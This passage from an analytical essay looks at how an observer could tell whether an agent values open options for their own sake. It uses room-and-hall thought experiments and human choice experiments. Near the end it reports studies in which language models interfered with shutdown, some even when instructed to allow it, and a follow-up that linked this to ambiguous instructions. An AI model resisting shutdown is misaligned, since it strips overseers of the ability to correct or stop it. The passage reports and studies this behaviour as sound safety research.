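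These results assume that the reward function stays the same when the environment changes. The art lover meets that assumption, because the paintings are worth 2 however many exits the hall has, but the mixed agent does not. If no single set of state rewards fits an agent's behaviour across environments, an observer can check whether the misfit varies with the number of exits. If it does, that would rule out the art lover, but not an agent that is uncertain about its goals, which also loses something when exits close.

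The assumption also bears on how we describe outcomes. Skalse and colleagues show that when the reward for an action can depend on the state it leads to, what an observer learns in one environment may put no limit on the average reward of an action whose results have changed. Relabelling outcomes by their option sets causes a similar problem. We cannot learn the value of "*b* with no alternative" from behaviour in a hall with three exits, because that outcome never occurs there. An objector who relabels outcomes can fit anything the mixed agent has done. To predict what the agent will do when an exit closes, though, the objector must assume some link between the labels, most naturally the bonus for each extra option.

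An observer also has to know what the agent thinks it can choose. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman and colleagues showing that such inferences can fail catastrophically when the observer is wrong about the choice set. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit to enter the full hall instead of an equally distant room with only *b*. An observer who believes that *b* is certain to be in both places would conclude that the agent values options for their own sake. But if the agent believes there is a 20 per cent chance that *b* will be gone, a goal agent would give up as much as 1.2 units, before discounting, to have *a* as a fallback.

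## Behavioural tests that tell the agents apart

An observer who controls both the option sets and what the agent knows about them can tell apart the four agents in the room and hall example with very few choices. In the tests below, as before, *a*, *b* and *c* are worth 6, 10 and 3 to the goal agent and the mixed agent, and the mixed agent gets a bonus of 1 for each extra option. The uncertain agent believes that exactly one of the three outcomes is worth 10 and that each is equally likely to be that one. Every outcome is certain to be where the observer says it is, and the agents do not discount.

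### Four choices between option sets

The brackets give each agent's values for the two sets, in the order in which the first column lists them:

| Choice | Goal agent | Uncertain agent | Counting agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. {*a*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*} | Larger set (6, 10) | Larger set (3.33, 10) | Larger set (1, 3) | Larger set (6, 12) |
| 2. {*b*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*} | Indifferent (10, 10) | Larger set (3.33, 10) | Larger set (1, 3) | Larger set (10, 12) |
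| 3. {*b*} or {*a*, *c*} | {*b*} (10, 6) | {*a*, *c*} (3.33, 6.67) | {*a*, *c*} (1, 2) | {*b*} (10, 7) |
| 4. Choice 2 again, after the agent learns that *b* is the outcome that pays | Indifferent (10, 10) | Indifferent (10, 10) | Larger set (1, 3) | Larger set (10, 12) |

Choice 1 is the original choice between the room and the hall. It doesn't tell the agents apart because all four enter the hall. Choice 2 puts *b* behind both doors, which removes the goal agent's only reason to prefer the hall. Choice 3 makes the agents choose between more options and the goal agent's favourite. Choice 4 removes the uncertain agent's reason for wanting more than one option.

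Choices 3 and 4 are enough to identify all four agents, since each agent gives a different pair of answers. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, calls a menu redundant if an experiment could drop it and still distinguish the same types of subject. By that definition, choices 1 and 2 are redundant. Choice 2 is still worth running because it gives a baseline for choice 4 and because the amount an agent will pay for the hall is informative. A mixed agent with a bonus of 5 would take {*a*, *c*} in choice 3, like the counting agent. But it would pay at most 10 to have the hall instead of {*b*}, whereas the counting agent would choose the hall at any fee.

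The observer should offer the sets two at a time. Kumar studies strict rankings of single alternatives, but one can treat each option set as an alternative. If two rankings differ only in the order of the bottom two alternatives, the only menu that can reveal the difference is the one containing just those two. The counting agent and the mixed agent both put the hall first and disagree only about whether {*b*} or {*a*, *c*} comes second. Both would therefore enter the hall if offered all three doors.

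### Telling a preference from a habit

The goal agent is indifferent in choice 2, so it may enter the hall every time simply because it usually turns right. Swapping the doors would expose that habit, but not a habit of picking the larger set when it is indifferent. A small fee for entering the hall controls for both habits because it ends the goal agent's indifference. With a fee of 0.1, the goal agent takes {*b*}, while the mixed agent enters the hall at any fee below 2. Before the announcement, the uncertain agent would accept a fee of up to 6.67.

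Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, used a price list to measure how strongly people preferred one work contract to another. They hired people online to do sums and let them choose between contracts, some of which offered one target and some two. Each question had eleven lines, which moved gradually from adding 50 cents to one contract to adding 50 cents to the other. The line at which a person switched contracts showed how strong the preference was. A person who gave up even one cent to keep a contract strictly preferred it, while a weaker preference looked like indifference.

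The list also helps identify careless participants. No contract in the main experiment could earn more than 40 cents, so participants who turned down the extra 50 cents were probably not paying attention. The same goes for those who switched back and forth. Only 124 of the 239 participants passed these checks. The share who seemed willing to pay for flexibility was 43 per cent without the checks and 35 per cent with them, so random answers can look like a preference for keeping options open.

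An agent that refuses to pay for the hall may be indifferent, or it may prefer the smaller set. Charging for {*b*} in a second run separates these cases, because an indifferent agent then moves to the hall. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment with this structure. One group had to pay to put off a privacy decision, another had to pay to settle it in advance, and a third served as the control.

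Another method lets the agent report a tie. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) lets people pick several items from each menu. The experimenter later draws one menu at random and asks for a final choice. People receive less money if their final choice is not among their earlier picks. If the menu were {*a*}, {*b*} and the hall, the goal agent could safely pick both {*b*} and the hall, while the other three agents would have reason to pick only the hall.

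### Removing the agent's uncertainty

Choice 4 works only if the agent believes the announcement. Suppose the uncertain agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the announcement is wrong and that *a* or *c* pays instead. It then values {*b*} at 9.5 and the hall at 10, so it will pay up to 0.5 for the hall. The most it will pay is 10 times its level of doubt, so at 20 per cent doubt it will pay up to 2, the same as the mixed agent.

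The observer can vary how good the evidence is, for example by first announcing the winner and later letting the agent watch *b* pay out. As its doubt shrinks, the uncertain agent's price falls towards 0. The mixed agent's price stays at 2 because it knew what *b* was worth all along. An agent that is uncertain and also has the mixed agent's bonus would pay 2 plus 10 times its doubt, so its price would fall only as far as 2. Any price that remains once the doubt is gone is evidence of a direct preference.

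Adding uncertainty is less informative. In a second treatment, Dean and McNeill offered contracts that paid 40 cents for either 30 or 70 sums, with equal probability. The computer drew the number after people chose a contract but before they started work. If people pay more for flexibility when the number is uncertain, uncertainty is part of the reason they want it. But the agent with both motives would also pay more, so a higher price doesn't rule out a direct preference.

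The observer can also check whether the agent later uses the options it gave something up to keep. Never using them suggests a direct preference for keeping options open, but using them does not rule one out. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, asked people the same questions several times. Most people varied their answers, even when the repetitions came one after another and the experimenters had told them to expect this. Varied choices therefore need not mean that a person's goal has changed. To account for this, the observer can repeat the choice immediately, before the agent can learn anything, and attribute to changing tastes only the variation beyond what these immediate repetitions show.

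Pooling data from different agents can hide a direct preference. Dean and McNeill observed only one choice per person under each contract, so they grouped people by which contracts they preferred and estimated choice frequencies for each group. Suppose three agents all pay to enter the hall, and one always takes *a*, one always *b* and one always *c*. Their pooled data look like the uncertain agent's, with each option used a third of the time, even though each agent has paid for two options it never uses.

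### More freedom without a better best option

The tests so far are cases of a general rule that Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, call a revelation principle. Suppose a person judges that set A offers more freedom of choice than set B, and that the best option in B is at least as good as the best option in A. If the person still judges A to be better overall, they reveal that they value freedom intrinsically.

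The principle has a mild case, in which the two sets' best options are equally good, and a strong case, in which the smaller set's best option is strictly better. If freedom means the number of options, choice 2 is the mild case for an agent that knows what it wants, and choice 3 is the strong case. The mixed agent with a bonus of 1 prefers the larger set only in the mild case, while the counting agent prefers it in both.

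The principle can give the wrong answer when an agent does not know its goal. The uncertain agent expects 3.33 from each outcome. If it is offered {*a*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*}, it could truthfully report that no outcome looks better than *a* and still prefer the larger set, only because it may later want something else. To rule out this explanation, the observer must add an option that the agent would not want under any taste it might plausibly develop.

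Ferreira and colleagues did this with hospitals. Their survey describes two patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, whose insurance plans allow them different hospitals for the same minor operation. Each hospital has a percentage rating for its staff and another for its comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was best overall. Four of the pairs show how the design works, with the staff rating first:

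| Plan with fewer hospitals | Plan with more hospitals | Could a change of taste make the second plan better? |
|---|---|---|
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 80/75 | Yes, if staff came to matter more |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 68/88 | No |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 20/30 | No |
| 81/92 | 80/80, 69/91, 71/89 | No |

In the second and third rows, the extra hospital is worse on both ratings than the two already in the plan. In the last row, the only hospital in the smaller plan beats all three in the larger one. The extra choice is therefore of no use, however a patient weighs staff against comfort. A participant who prefers the larger plan in these rows can't be doing so in case they change their mind about what matters.

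A similar option in the hall would be a damaged copy of *b*, worth somewhat less than *b* in every circumstance. The goal agent and the uncertain agent are indifferent between {*b*} and a set that also contains the damaged copy, while the counting agent and the mixed agent prefer the larger set. This test gives the same results as choice 4 but doesn't rely on an announcement that the agent might doubt.

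Participants may still consider attributes the survey leaves out. For example, a plan with more hospitals is more likely to include one close to home, which is an instrumental reason to want that plan. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this could explain some of their comparisons, but that hardly anyone would choose a hospital rated 20/30 because it was nearby. Making the extra option much worse therefore controls for attributes the observer has not thought of.

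Letting agents choose their own option sets creates a further complication. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) observe in a working-paper version of *Freedom Counts* that people who choose their own menus keep their freedom overall, whichever menu they take. Someone who could have had the hall but picks {*b*} still had alternatives. An agent that values having had a choice at some point could be satisfied before it goes through either door. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this by asking participants about plans that patients already had, but the answers may then depend on what participants think those patients would prefer. With an artificial agent, the observer could assign the set by lottery and see whether the agent will give something up to improve its odds of getting the larger one.

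### Changing the outcome the agent wants

An observer can learn more from agents that act over many steps, because they can spend effort on keeping options open. Suppose the agent is in the hall and each exit will close unless the agent gives up 0.5 of reward to keep it open. The goal agent keeps only *b* open. If its goal changes so that *c* is worth 10 and *b* is worth 3, it keeps only *c* open. The uncertain agent keeps all three exits open until it learns which outcome is rewarded, and then keeps only one open. The counting agent and the mixed agent keep all three open both before and after the change.

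If the charge for maintaining an exit is more than 1, the mixed agent maintains only its favourite, so it looks like the goal agent. Letting the agent keep any two exits without charge then separates the mixed agent from the counting agent. The mixed agent always includes its current favourite, while the counting agent is indifferent among the three possible pairs.

Habit can look like a direct preference here too, because an agent that learned to keep every exit open under its old goal may continue after the goal changes. The observer should first give the agent time to adjust and confirm that it has adopted the new goal, by checking which exit it takes when all of them stay open without any effort on its part. The change can also create a false positive, because an agent that has seen its goal change once may be uncertain whether it will change again, and so have good reason to keep all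 three exits open. Giving different goals to separate copies of an AI system, or to different people, is safer than changing one agent's goal partway through.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that keeps the agent's goal fixed and changes how the agent can achieve it. By their first definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

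At the two doors, the observer can guarantee *b* in the room as well as the hall. The goal agent then values both at 10, which shows that it was going to the hall to get *b*. The counting agent still prefers the hall by 3 to 2, and the mixed agent by 12 to 11. For the uncertain agent, the observer must guarantee whichever outcome turns out to be valuable. The agent then values the room at 10 too.

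The test has to guarantee the outcome rather than the open options. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that acquires beans, operates an espresso machine and resists being switched off, all in order to fetch coffee. They count each step as intended because the robot would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. Likewise, an agent that keeps options open as a fallback would stop working to preserve them if they were sure to stay open. An agent that values open options for their own sake would also stop, so guaranteeing the options cannot tell the two apart.

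Some agents act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues' refined definition covers someone who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but who would keep the money if giving had only one of these benefits. The mixed agent also has two reasons to prefer the hall, worth 12, to the room, worth 6. Replacing *a* in the room with *b* raises the room's value to 10. Keeping *a* and adding two inferior options raises it to 8. Only both changes together make the room as good as the hall.

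Ward and colleagues show that intentions inferred from an agent's behaviour match the agent's own reasons if it adapts optimally when its circumstances change, and adapts only to gain utility. An agent that acts out of habit or has not noticed the guarantee does not meet that condition.

### Offering the same outcome twice

The observer can also add a second exit that leads to the same *b*. Neither the goal agent nor the uncertain agent gains anything, because the second exit is valuable only when the first one is. An agent that counts exits prefers the room with two, but one that counts distinct outcomes is indifferent, so indifference here does not rule out a direct preference for options.

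A spare exit has ordinary value if the first one might jam, so a single lock should open or block both exits together. If both exits lead to equally valuable outcomes, the agent may also use the second one half of the time without caring whether it is there. To control for such ties, Ahn and Sarver alter the options slightly and check whether the agent still chooses the added one. If the second exit led to something worth slightly less, such as 9.9, the goal agent would stop using it.

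Artificial agents often value duplicates because of how developers train them. The entropy term in many training methods acts as an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for trying different things. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) discuss a choice among three actions, two of which lead to the same state. An agent that makes its actions as unpredictable as possible takes each action a third of the time, so it reaches the shared state two thirds of the time. An agent that makes the next state as unpredictable as possible reaches each of the two states half the time. If each action has only one possible result, the second objective amounts to adding the probabilities of actions with the same result before calculating the entropy.

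Changing the number of duplicates can show whether an agent has an exploration bonus. At a temperature of 5, a room with *n* exits to *b* has a soft value of 10 + 5 ln *n*. Adding a second, third and fourth exit raises this by about 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4. A mixed agent that counted exits would gain 1 each time. Baram and colleagues built a four-room grid suited to this kind of comparison, in which the agent has *n* redundant actions for moving right.

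Switching off the exploration bonus before the test may not be enough, because the system can keep habits it learned while the bonus was on, such as entering places with many exits. Training it further without the bonus, then testing it in an unfamiliar layout, gives those habits a chance to fade. If the system still gives up reward for duplicate options, something other than the bonus is probably the cause.

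### Waiting when the goal is within reach

An agent that wants *b* and is standing next to it should take it, especially if waiting reduces the reward. With a discount rate of 0.9, the goal agent loses 1 by taking *b* one step later. An agent with a plain bonus for options at every step may never take it, as in the comparison with reward shaping. At this discount rate, it waits in the hall forever if the bonus for each of the two extra options is more than 0.5 per step.

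The original counting and mixed agents still take *b*, because they gain nothing by staying in the hall. If an agent commits, we can therefore rule out a sufficiently large running bonus for open options, but not a one-off preference for larger sets.

An agent can also have good instrumental reasons to wait. If the uncertain agent will learn after one step which outcome gives the reward, waiting is worth 9 to it and guessing now is worth 3.33, so it should wait once and then commit. An agent that does not discount future reward may wait simply because delay does not reduce its return. The observer can rule out both explanations by telling the agent what each outcome is worth, making clear that it will learn nothing more, and subtracting a little reward for each step of delay.

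### Mistakes and information

An agent that expects to make mistakes may prefer a larger or a smaller set, depending on the kind of mistake. If it expects to fail to get through the exit to *b* one time in five, and can then try another exit, it will give up 1.2 to have *a* as a fallback. The goal agent would give up the same amount when it had a 20 per cent chance of losing *b*. If the agent instead expects to pick an exit at random one time in ten, the hall is worth about 9.63 and {*b*} is worth 10, so it prefers the smaller set. These random choices would also reduce what a mixed agent would give up for the hall from 2 to about 1.63. The observer can remove both effects by asking the agent to name the outcome it wants and then delivering that outcome directly.

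Where that isn't possible, the observer can vary how much harm a mistake would do. Ferreira and colleagues add three hospitals to the same pair: one slightly worse (68/88), one bad (60/60) and one very bad (20/30). Each adds one option, so all three additions are equal by a pure count, but someone who fears that the patient will choose badly should object more as the added hospital gets worse. The sequence also helps detect random answers, because anyone who values freedom enough to welcome the very bad hospital should also welcome the other two.

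Extra options may also carry information. If people usually stock halls with better goods than rooms, an agent might take the three exits as a sign that the hall's *b* is in better condition. The observer can prevent this inference by tossing a coin to decide which door gets the extra exits and telling the agent so. An agent that will face the same outcomes again may also want *a* and *c* in its set to try them and learn what they are worth. In that case, the observer can make the choice the agent's last, or give it the same information whichever door it takes.

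### Agents that no finite set of tests separates

For any finite set of tests, some agents with different objectives will make the same choices. Suppose the largest set in the tests has *n* options and the smallest difference in value that the tests can detect is *f*. A mixed agent whose bonus is below *f*/(*n* − 1) will then make the same choices as a goal agent that breaks ties in favour of larger sets. With three options and a smallest fee of 0.01, the tests cannot detect a bonus below 0.005. A hall with a thousand options would reveal a bonus of 0.004, but not a small enough one. Similarly, only a test with more than a hundred options can distinguish the counting agent from an agent that stops counting at a hundred.

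Further tests can separate each of these pairs. For other pairs, more choices of the same kind never help:

- **The goal agent and an agent with a potential-based reward for options.** The added rewards cancel, so the two agents have the same best choices in every environment, as long as the reward keeps track of how many options there are.
- **The entropy-regularised agent and its twin with randomly shifting tastes.** The two make every choice with the same probabilities. An announcement could separate them only if someone knew how the twin's tastes were about to shift.
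- **A counting agent with no favourite outcome and an uncertain agent whose tastes are private.** The match between these two agents with three outcomes extends to any finite list. If the counting agent values each option at a fixed amount, an uncertain agent with a suitable payoff pays the same prices for every set and takes each outcome equally often.

For the last pair, the observer could still try the damaged copy of *b*. The counting agent will give something up for it, but so will an uncertain agent that thinks it might come to like the damaged copy best. To reject that explanation, the observer has to assume that such a taste is implausible, because the agent's choices can't establish this.

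## What experiments on people and AI systems have found

In a large survey, many people preferred a health insurance plan that listed more hospitals even when nobody would have a reason to use the extra ones. In a laboratory experiment by two of the economists who ran the survey, students valued a set of websites less than the best website in the set by itself. Neither result fits the goal agent. The second doesn't fit any of the four agents in the room and the hall, since none of them would give something up to have fewer options when the best option stays the same.

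### Hospital plans in ten countries

Ferreira and colleagues' survey about Mr Green, Mr Yellow and their hospitals ran in March 2021 in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 4,902 participants matched their countries' populations in age and gender, and each received about €2. They read that the two patients would spend four days recovering from a minor operation, and that the choice of hospital would not affect the patients' health.

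A participant could reveal an intrinsic value of freedom only in comparisons where they judged that one plan offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. The average participant made this judgement in about 7 of the 15 comparisons. In 48 per cent of these cases, the participant also said the plan with more freedom was better overall. Among participants who had at least one such case, 85 per cent gave this answer at least once and 58 per cent at least three times.

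The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because one careless answer is enough for a participant to be counted in it. Suppose someone cares only about the best hospital but answers at random 30 per cent of the time, the average error rate the paper estimates for the question about the better plan. A random answer has a one in three chance of favouring the plan with more freedom, so this person would seem to value freedom in 10 per cent of cases. Over seven cases, the chance of this happening at least once is 52 per cent, but the chance of it happening three or more times is less than 3 per cent. Such errors therefore can't explain why 58 per cent of participants seemed to value freedom at least three times.

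Ferreira and colleagues also checked whether people who welcomed a very bad extra hospital welcomed the less bad ones too, and whether people who gave up a much better hospital for a longer list also gave up a slightly better one. Participants were consistent in at least 73.5 per cent of cases for every such pair of questions except one, which had 65.5 per cent. The results changed little when they removed people who had made obvious mistakes, such as calling a hospital rated 60/60 better than one rated 80/80.

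### What participants thought of useless hospitals

Seven of the comparisons come close to the unused-option test, because no weighting of staff against comfort could make the larger plan's extra choice useful. The table shows which plan all participants, in per cent, thought was better overall. The staff rating comes first:

| Smaller plan | Larger plan | Larger is better | Smaller is better | Equally good |
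|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 68/88 | 40.7 | 14.5 | 44.8 |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 60/60 | 35.6 | 18.8 | 45.7 |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 20/30 | 24.6 | 27.6 | 47.7 |
| 80/75, 95/95 | The same two and 71/89 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 64.3 |
| 81/92 | 79/90, 77/91, 80/87 | 28.7 | 51.8 | 19.5 |
| 81/92 | 80/80, 69/91, 71/89 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 16.9 |
| 81/92 | 70/70, 50/71, 72/65 | 15.9 | 72.5 | 11.6 |

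In the first four rows, a goal agent would rate the plans equally good, and random errors would favour the larger and the smaller plan about equally often. In three of these rows, clearly more people preferred the larger plan, so the preference for larger plans was real. But this preference depended on the quality of the extra hospital. When that hospital was very bad, slightly more people preferred the plan without it.

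Ferreira and colleagues give a higher figure for the very bad hospital. They find an intrinsic value of freedom in 48.78 per cent of the 3,403 relevant cases, or about 1,660 people. Yet only about 1,206 people in the whole sample preferred the larger plan, so at least 450 of the 1,660 must have preferred the smaller plan after saying it offered more freedom. This fits the paper's definition, which lets participants decide what counts as freedom, but these people weren't showing a preference for an extra option.

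The last three rows are harder tests, because choosing the larger plan means giving up the best hospital. Among participants who agreed that 81/92 was strictly the best hospital and that the larger plan offered more freedom, 28 per cent still preferred the larger plan in the first of these rows, 26 per cent in the second and 16 per cent in the third. Only 2.5 per cent of the sample preferred a plan with a single hospital rated 60/60 to one with a single hospital rated 80/80. The gap suggests that a minority would give up the best hospital for more options, although comparing four hospitals is harder than comparing two and probably produces more mistakes.

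Across all comparisons where a preference for flexibility can't explain the answers, participants still favoured the plan they thought offered more freedom in 40 per cent of the relevant cases.

### Counting freedom and judging plans

The survey also helps show how many people resemble the goal agent or the counting agent. The economists found which of 23 rules for ranking option sets best fitted each participant's answers. When asked which patient had more freedom, 68 per cent of participants fitted a rule based mainly on the number of hospitals, including the 38 per cent who fitted the pure counting rule.

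When asked which plan was better overall, only 16 per cent of participants fitted a rule of this kind. The most common single rule was the goal agent's, which ranks plans only by their best hospital, but just 14 per cent fitted it. Another 12 per cent ranked plans by their best hospital and used the number of hospitals to break ties, as the mixed agent would with a very small bonus. The rules also fitted answers to this question less well, with an average error rate of 30 per cent, against 21 per cent for the question about freedom. Most people seem to count options when they think about freedom, but they don't judge a plan by its freedom alone.

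These patterns were similar across countries. After the economists adjusted for differences such as age and education, the average number of times a participant revealed an intrinsic value of freedom ranged from 2.89 in France to 3.98 in Turkey.

The survey does leave some other explanations open:

- **Nothing was at stake.** Participants gave up no money or effort for either patient, so their answers don't show what they would pay for extra options.
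- **The questions may have suggested the answer.** Participants always said which plan offered more freedom before they said which was better. This may have led them to give freedom more weight than they otherwise would.
- **The plans were for other people.** A participant who sees no value in useless options may still think that Mr Green would enjoy having them. Ferreira and colleagues think this is unlikely to drive their results, but they can't rule it out.

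### Students who valued a set below its best option

The experiment in *On Attitudes to Choice* (Le Lec and Tarroux, 2020) did have real stakes. *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (Le Lec, 2019) describes it in detail. Seventy-two people, nearly all students, came to a laboratory in Rennes and said how much money they would accept instead of half an hour's access to a website. The four websites belonged to three French television channels and the newspaper *Le Monde*. Participants valued each website separately and then all 15 sets they could form from the four, including sets with only one website.

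To make these answers real decisions, the computer randomly picked one valuation task and one price from a list at the end. If the participant had valued the set at more than the price, they chose one website from it and could use only that site for the next 30 minutes. Otherwise, they received the money and spent the 30 minutes in front of a blank screen. Everyone stayed in the laboratory, so they could not replace the missing options at home.

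Participants valued a set of websites at €2.20 on average. This was about 45 cents less than the same person's value for the best website in the set, a gap of roughly 20 per cent. Two other ways of measuring the best website's value gave gaps of about 26 and 33 cents. The gap grew with the number of websites, to between 53 and 77 cents for the set of all four. About half of the participants were averse to choice on average, while 25 to 30 per cent preferred more choice.

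Random variation in the answers could create a gap like this. Suppose two websites are each worth €2 to someone who happens to say €2.30 for one and €1.70 for the other. The best website appears to be worth €2.30, so a correct valuation of €2 for the pair looks like an aversion to choice. Le Lec and Tarroux therefore also identified the best website from the values people gave to the sets that contained it, and the gap remained. They also found that adding an inferior website to a set lowered the value people gave it by about 10 cents, although the same random variation would have made people appear to like choice in this test.

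The researchers also considered whether students had mistakenly thought that the computer would choose a website for them at random. Excluding those who got a control question about this wrong made little difference. Most participants also valued a set at more than the average value of the websites in it, which would be odd if they expected a random pick.

### Fear of mistakes or a rough average

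Le Lec presents two explanations that fit the data. The first is that people fear they will choose badly later, perhaps because they will be distracted or in a different mood, so they see each inferior option as a possible mistake. The second is that people don't think through the later choice at all and value the set at roughly a weighted average of the values of its options.

For fear of making a mistake to produce the average values in the experiment, people would need to expect to slip and pick a website at random, instead of choosing the best one, between about half and two thirds of the time. Of the participants who ended up with a set of two or more websites, 16 made a choice, and all 16 took the one they had valued most. The sample is small, but it gives people little reason for such a strong fear. Le Lec notes that regret or a sense of responsibility could make a mistake feel worse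 than the loss of value alone, in which case a lower expected error rate would be enough to explain the values.

The averaging explanation doesn't require such pessimism, and it also accounts for the effect of quality. Adding a website worth less than the existing set lowered the set's value by more than 30 cents. Adding one worth more than the set, but less than its best website, raised the value by about €1. An average would change in the same way, while the value of the best website would stay the same in both cases. Noise may account for part of the increase, because people would tend to give a higher value to a set they had undervalued by chance when they saw it again with an extra website.

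Temptation is a less likely cause, because in Rennes even adding Arte, the most highbrow of the television channels, reduced the value of a set. In their working paper, Ferreira and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which more than a quarter of the participants did prefer to remove a tempting option from their own set.

### Why the two studies disagree

Le Lec and Tarroux also co-wrote the hospital survey, which offers an explanation for the conflict. In the laboratory, participants considered restricting their own choices, while in the survey an insurance plan had already restricted someone else's. Ferreira and colleagues add that the psychological burden of choosing was more noticeable in the laboratory, where participants would have to make the choice themselves. People can therefore dislike having to choose and still think that others should have a choice.

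The survey gives some support to this explanation. The share of participants who preferred the smaller plan rose from 14.5 to 27.6 per cent as the extra hospital went from slightly inferior to very bad, as we would expect if they worried that a patient would make a mistake. Even people who otherwise judged plans by their best hospital showed the pattern. Of the 158 who departed from that rule when the extra hospital was very bad, 131 chose the smaller plan.

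But the two studies differ in too many ways for us to know which difference matters. Only one used real stakes. One asked participants to price each set separately, while the other showed two plans side by side and drew attention to freedom. They also used different participants and goods. An experiment could test the explanation directly by using the same goods throughout and changing only who would make the final choice.

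In *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde tested whether the same person could like having a choice in one set of options and dislike it in another. They suspected that this would depend on whether the person could compare the options, and on when the person became able to compare them. They found that attitudes varied across sets and depended on people's preferences over the options. A result from one set, such as four familiar websites, may therefore not apply to another.

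Neither study gave people much reason to keep options open out of uncertainty about what they would later want. The websites were familiar and the choice came soon after the valuations, so tastes had little time to change. Le Lec suggests a longer delay might bring out a preference for flexibility. The Rennes result therefore doesn't show that people would refuse extra options when they have a good reason to want them.

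### Paying to stay in control

People may value making a decision themselves even if they don't value having more options. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a method for separating the value of holding a decision right from the value of what its holder can achieve with it. A large majority of participants valued the right itself, beyond what they could achieve with it.

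This is evidence of an intrinsic preference, but not of the counting agent's preference. When someone hands another person the right to decide between two options, the options stay the same and only the person choosing changes. In the hall, the corresponding test would be whether the agent will give something up to take *b* itself instead of having someone deliver *b* for certain. The counting agent as defined so far has no reason to make that sacrifice.

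People may also want control for several reasons. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, compared independence from others, power, and self-reliance as motives in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries attached a significant intrinsic value to control, but self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. Wanting power over others seems to have contributed little in these experiments.

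### Paying to keep doors from closing

The experiments closest in form to the room and the hall used doors on a computer screen. *Keeping doors open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) reports four experiments with "door games", in which players clicked on doors to enter rooms and then clicked inside the rooms to earn money. In one condition, all three rooms stayed available. In another, each click elsewhere shrank an unused door by a fifteenth of its original width, so a player who ignored a door for 15 clicks lost it for good.

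When doors could disappear, players spent more effort and money on keeping them open, even when the rooms behind them seemed of little interest. They spent more than they could gain from the rooms. A goal agent that knew what each room paid would have let the low-paying ones disappear.

Both the counting agent and an agent that dislikes losing things would have kept the doors open. Shin writes in *Three essays in marketing* that the last of the experiments gives initial evidence for a type of loss aversion rather than a desire for flexibility. Loss aversion means that losing something counts for more than gaining the same thing. Suppose an agent in the hall would give up 0.5 to stop the exit to *c* from closing, but nothing to have that exit opened in a hall that had never had one. That agent isn't attached to the number of options. The counting agent would give something up in both cases.

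A player who doesn't yet know what the rooms pay has another reason to keep them all open, since a room that looks poor after a few clicks might turn out to be good. Telling players exactly what every room pays would remove this reason, but not the habit of returning to a door because it has started to shrink.

### Language models and shutdown

For AI systems, the closest evidence concerns shutdown. A system that is shut down partway through a task can no longer do anything, so resisting shutdown keeps its options open. Resisting also lets the system finish the task, so an experimenter has to separate these two possible reasons for resisting.

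Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave language models a simple task and warned them that their computer was about to shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. The highest rate of interference was 97 per cent. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the model was instructed to allow the shutdown, and on how much the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

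In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which examined an earlier version of this set-up, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler cause: ambiguous instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it saw finishing the task as its main goal. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting. The same change also ended the resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

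This comparison changed only what the instructions asked for and kept the model's options the same, so it is good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused the resistance in those three models. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying in operation, because a model with such a preference might still follow a clear instruction. Ambiguity may not explain every case. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to allow a shutdown when the instruction to do so was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions. But even a model that ignores a clear instruction may only be giving too much weight to its task. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies and may behave differently.

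In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated language models' empowerment, or how much control they have, from the text they exchanged with their surroundings in language games and while browsing the web. Models with higher estimates also tended to do better at their tasks. We would expect this from a goal agent that is good at getting what it wants, since having an effect on one's surroundings is useful for most tasks. The estimates therefore describe a model's abilities and situation, and don't show that it values control.

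None of these three studies ran the unused-option test, which would offer a model an extra option it had no use for and check whether the model gave something up to have it. A shutdown experiment could come close to this test by guaranteeing that the task will be completed whether or not the model stays on. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task would then have no reason to resist, but a model that values having options still would.

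## What the theorems on option-seeking AI prove

Several mathematical results predict that AI agents will tend to avoid shutdown and enter states with many options. These results cover large collections of possible agents, and every agent in such a collection can be a goal agent.

Suppose the left door leads only to outcome *d*, and the right door leads to a choice of *a*, *b* or *c*. A large population of goal agents faces these doors. Each agent has its own goal, which gives each of the four outcomes a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

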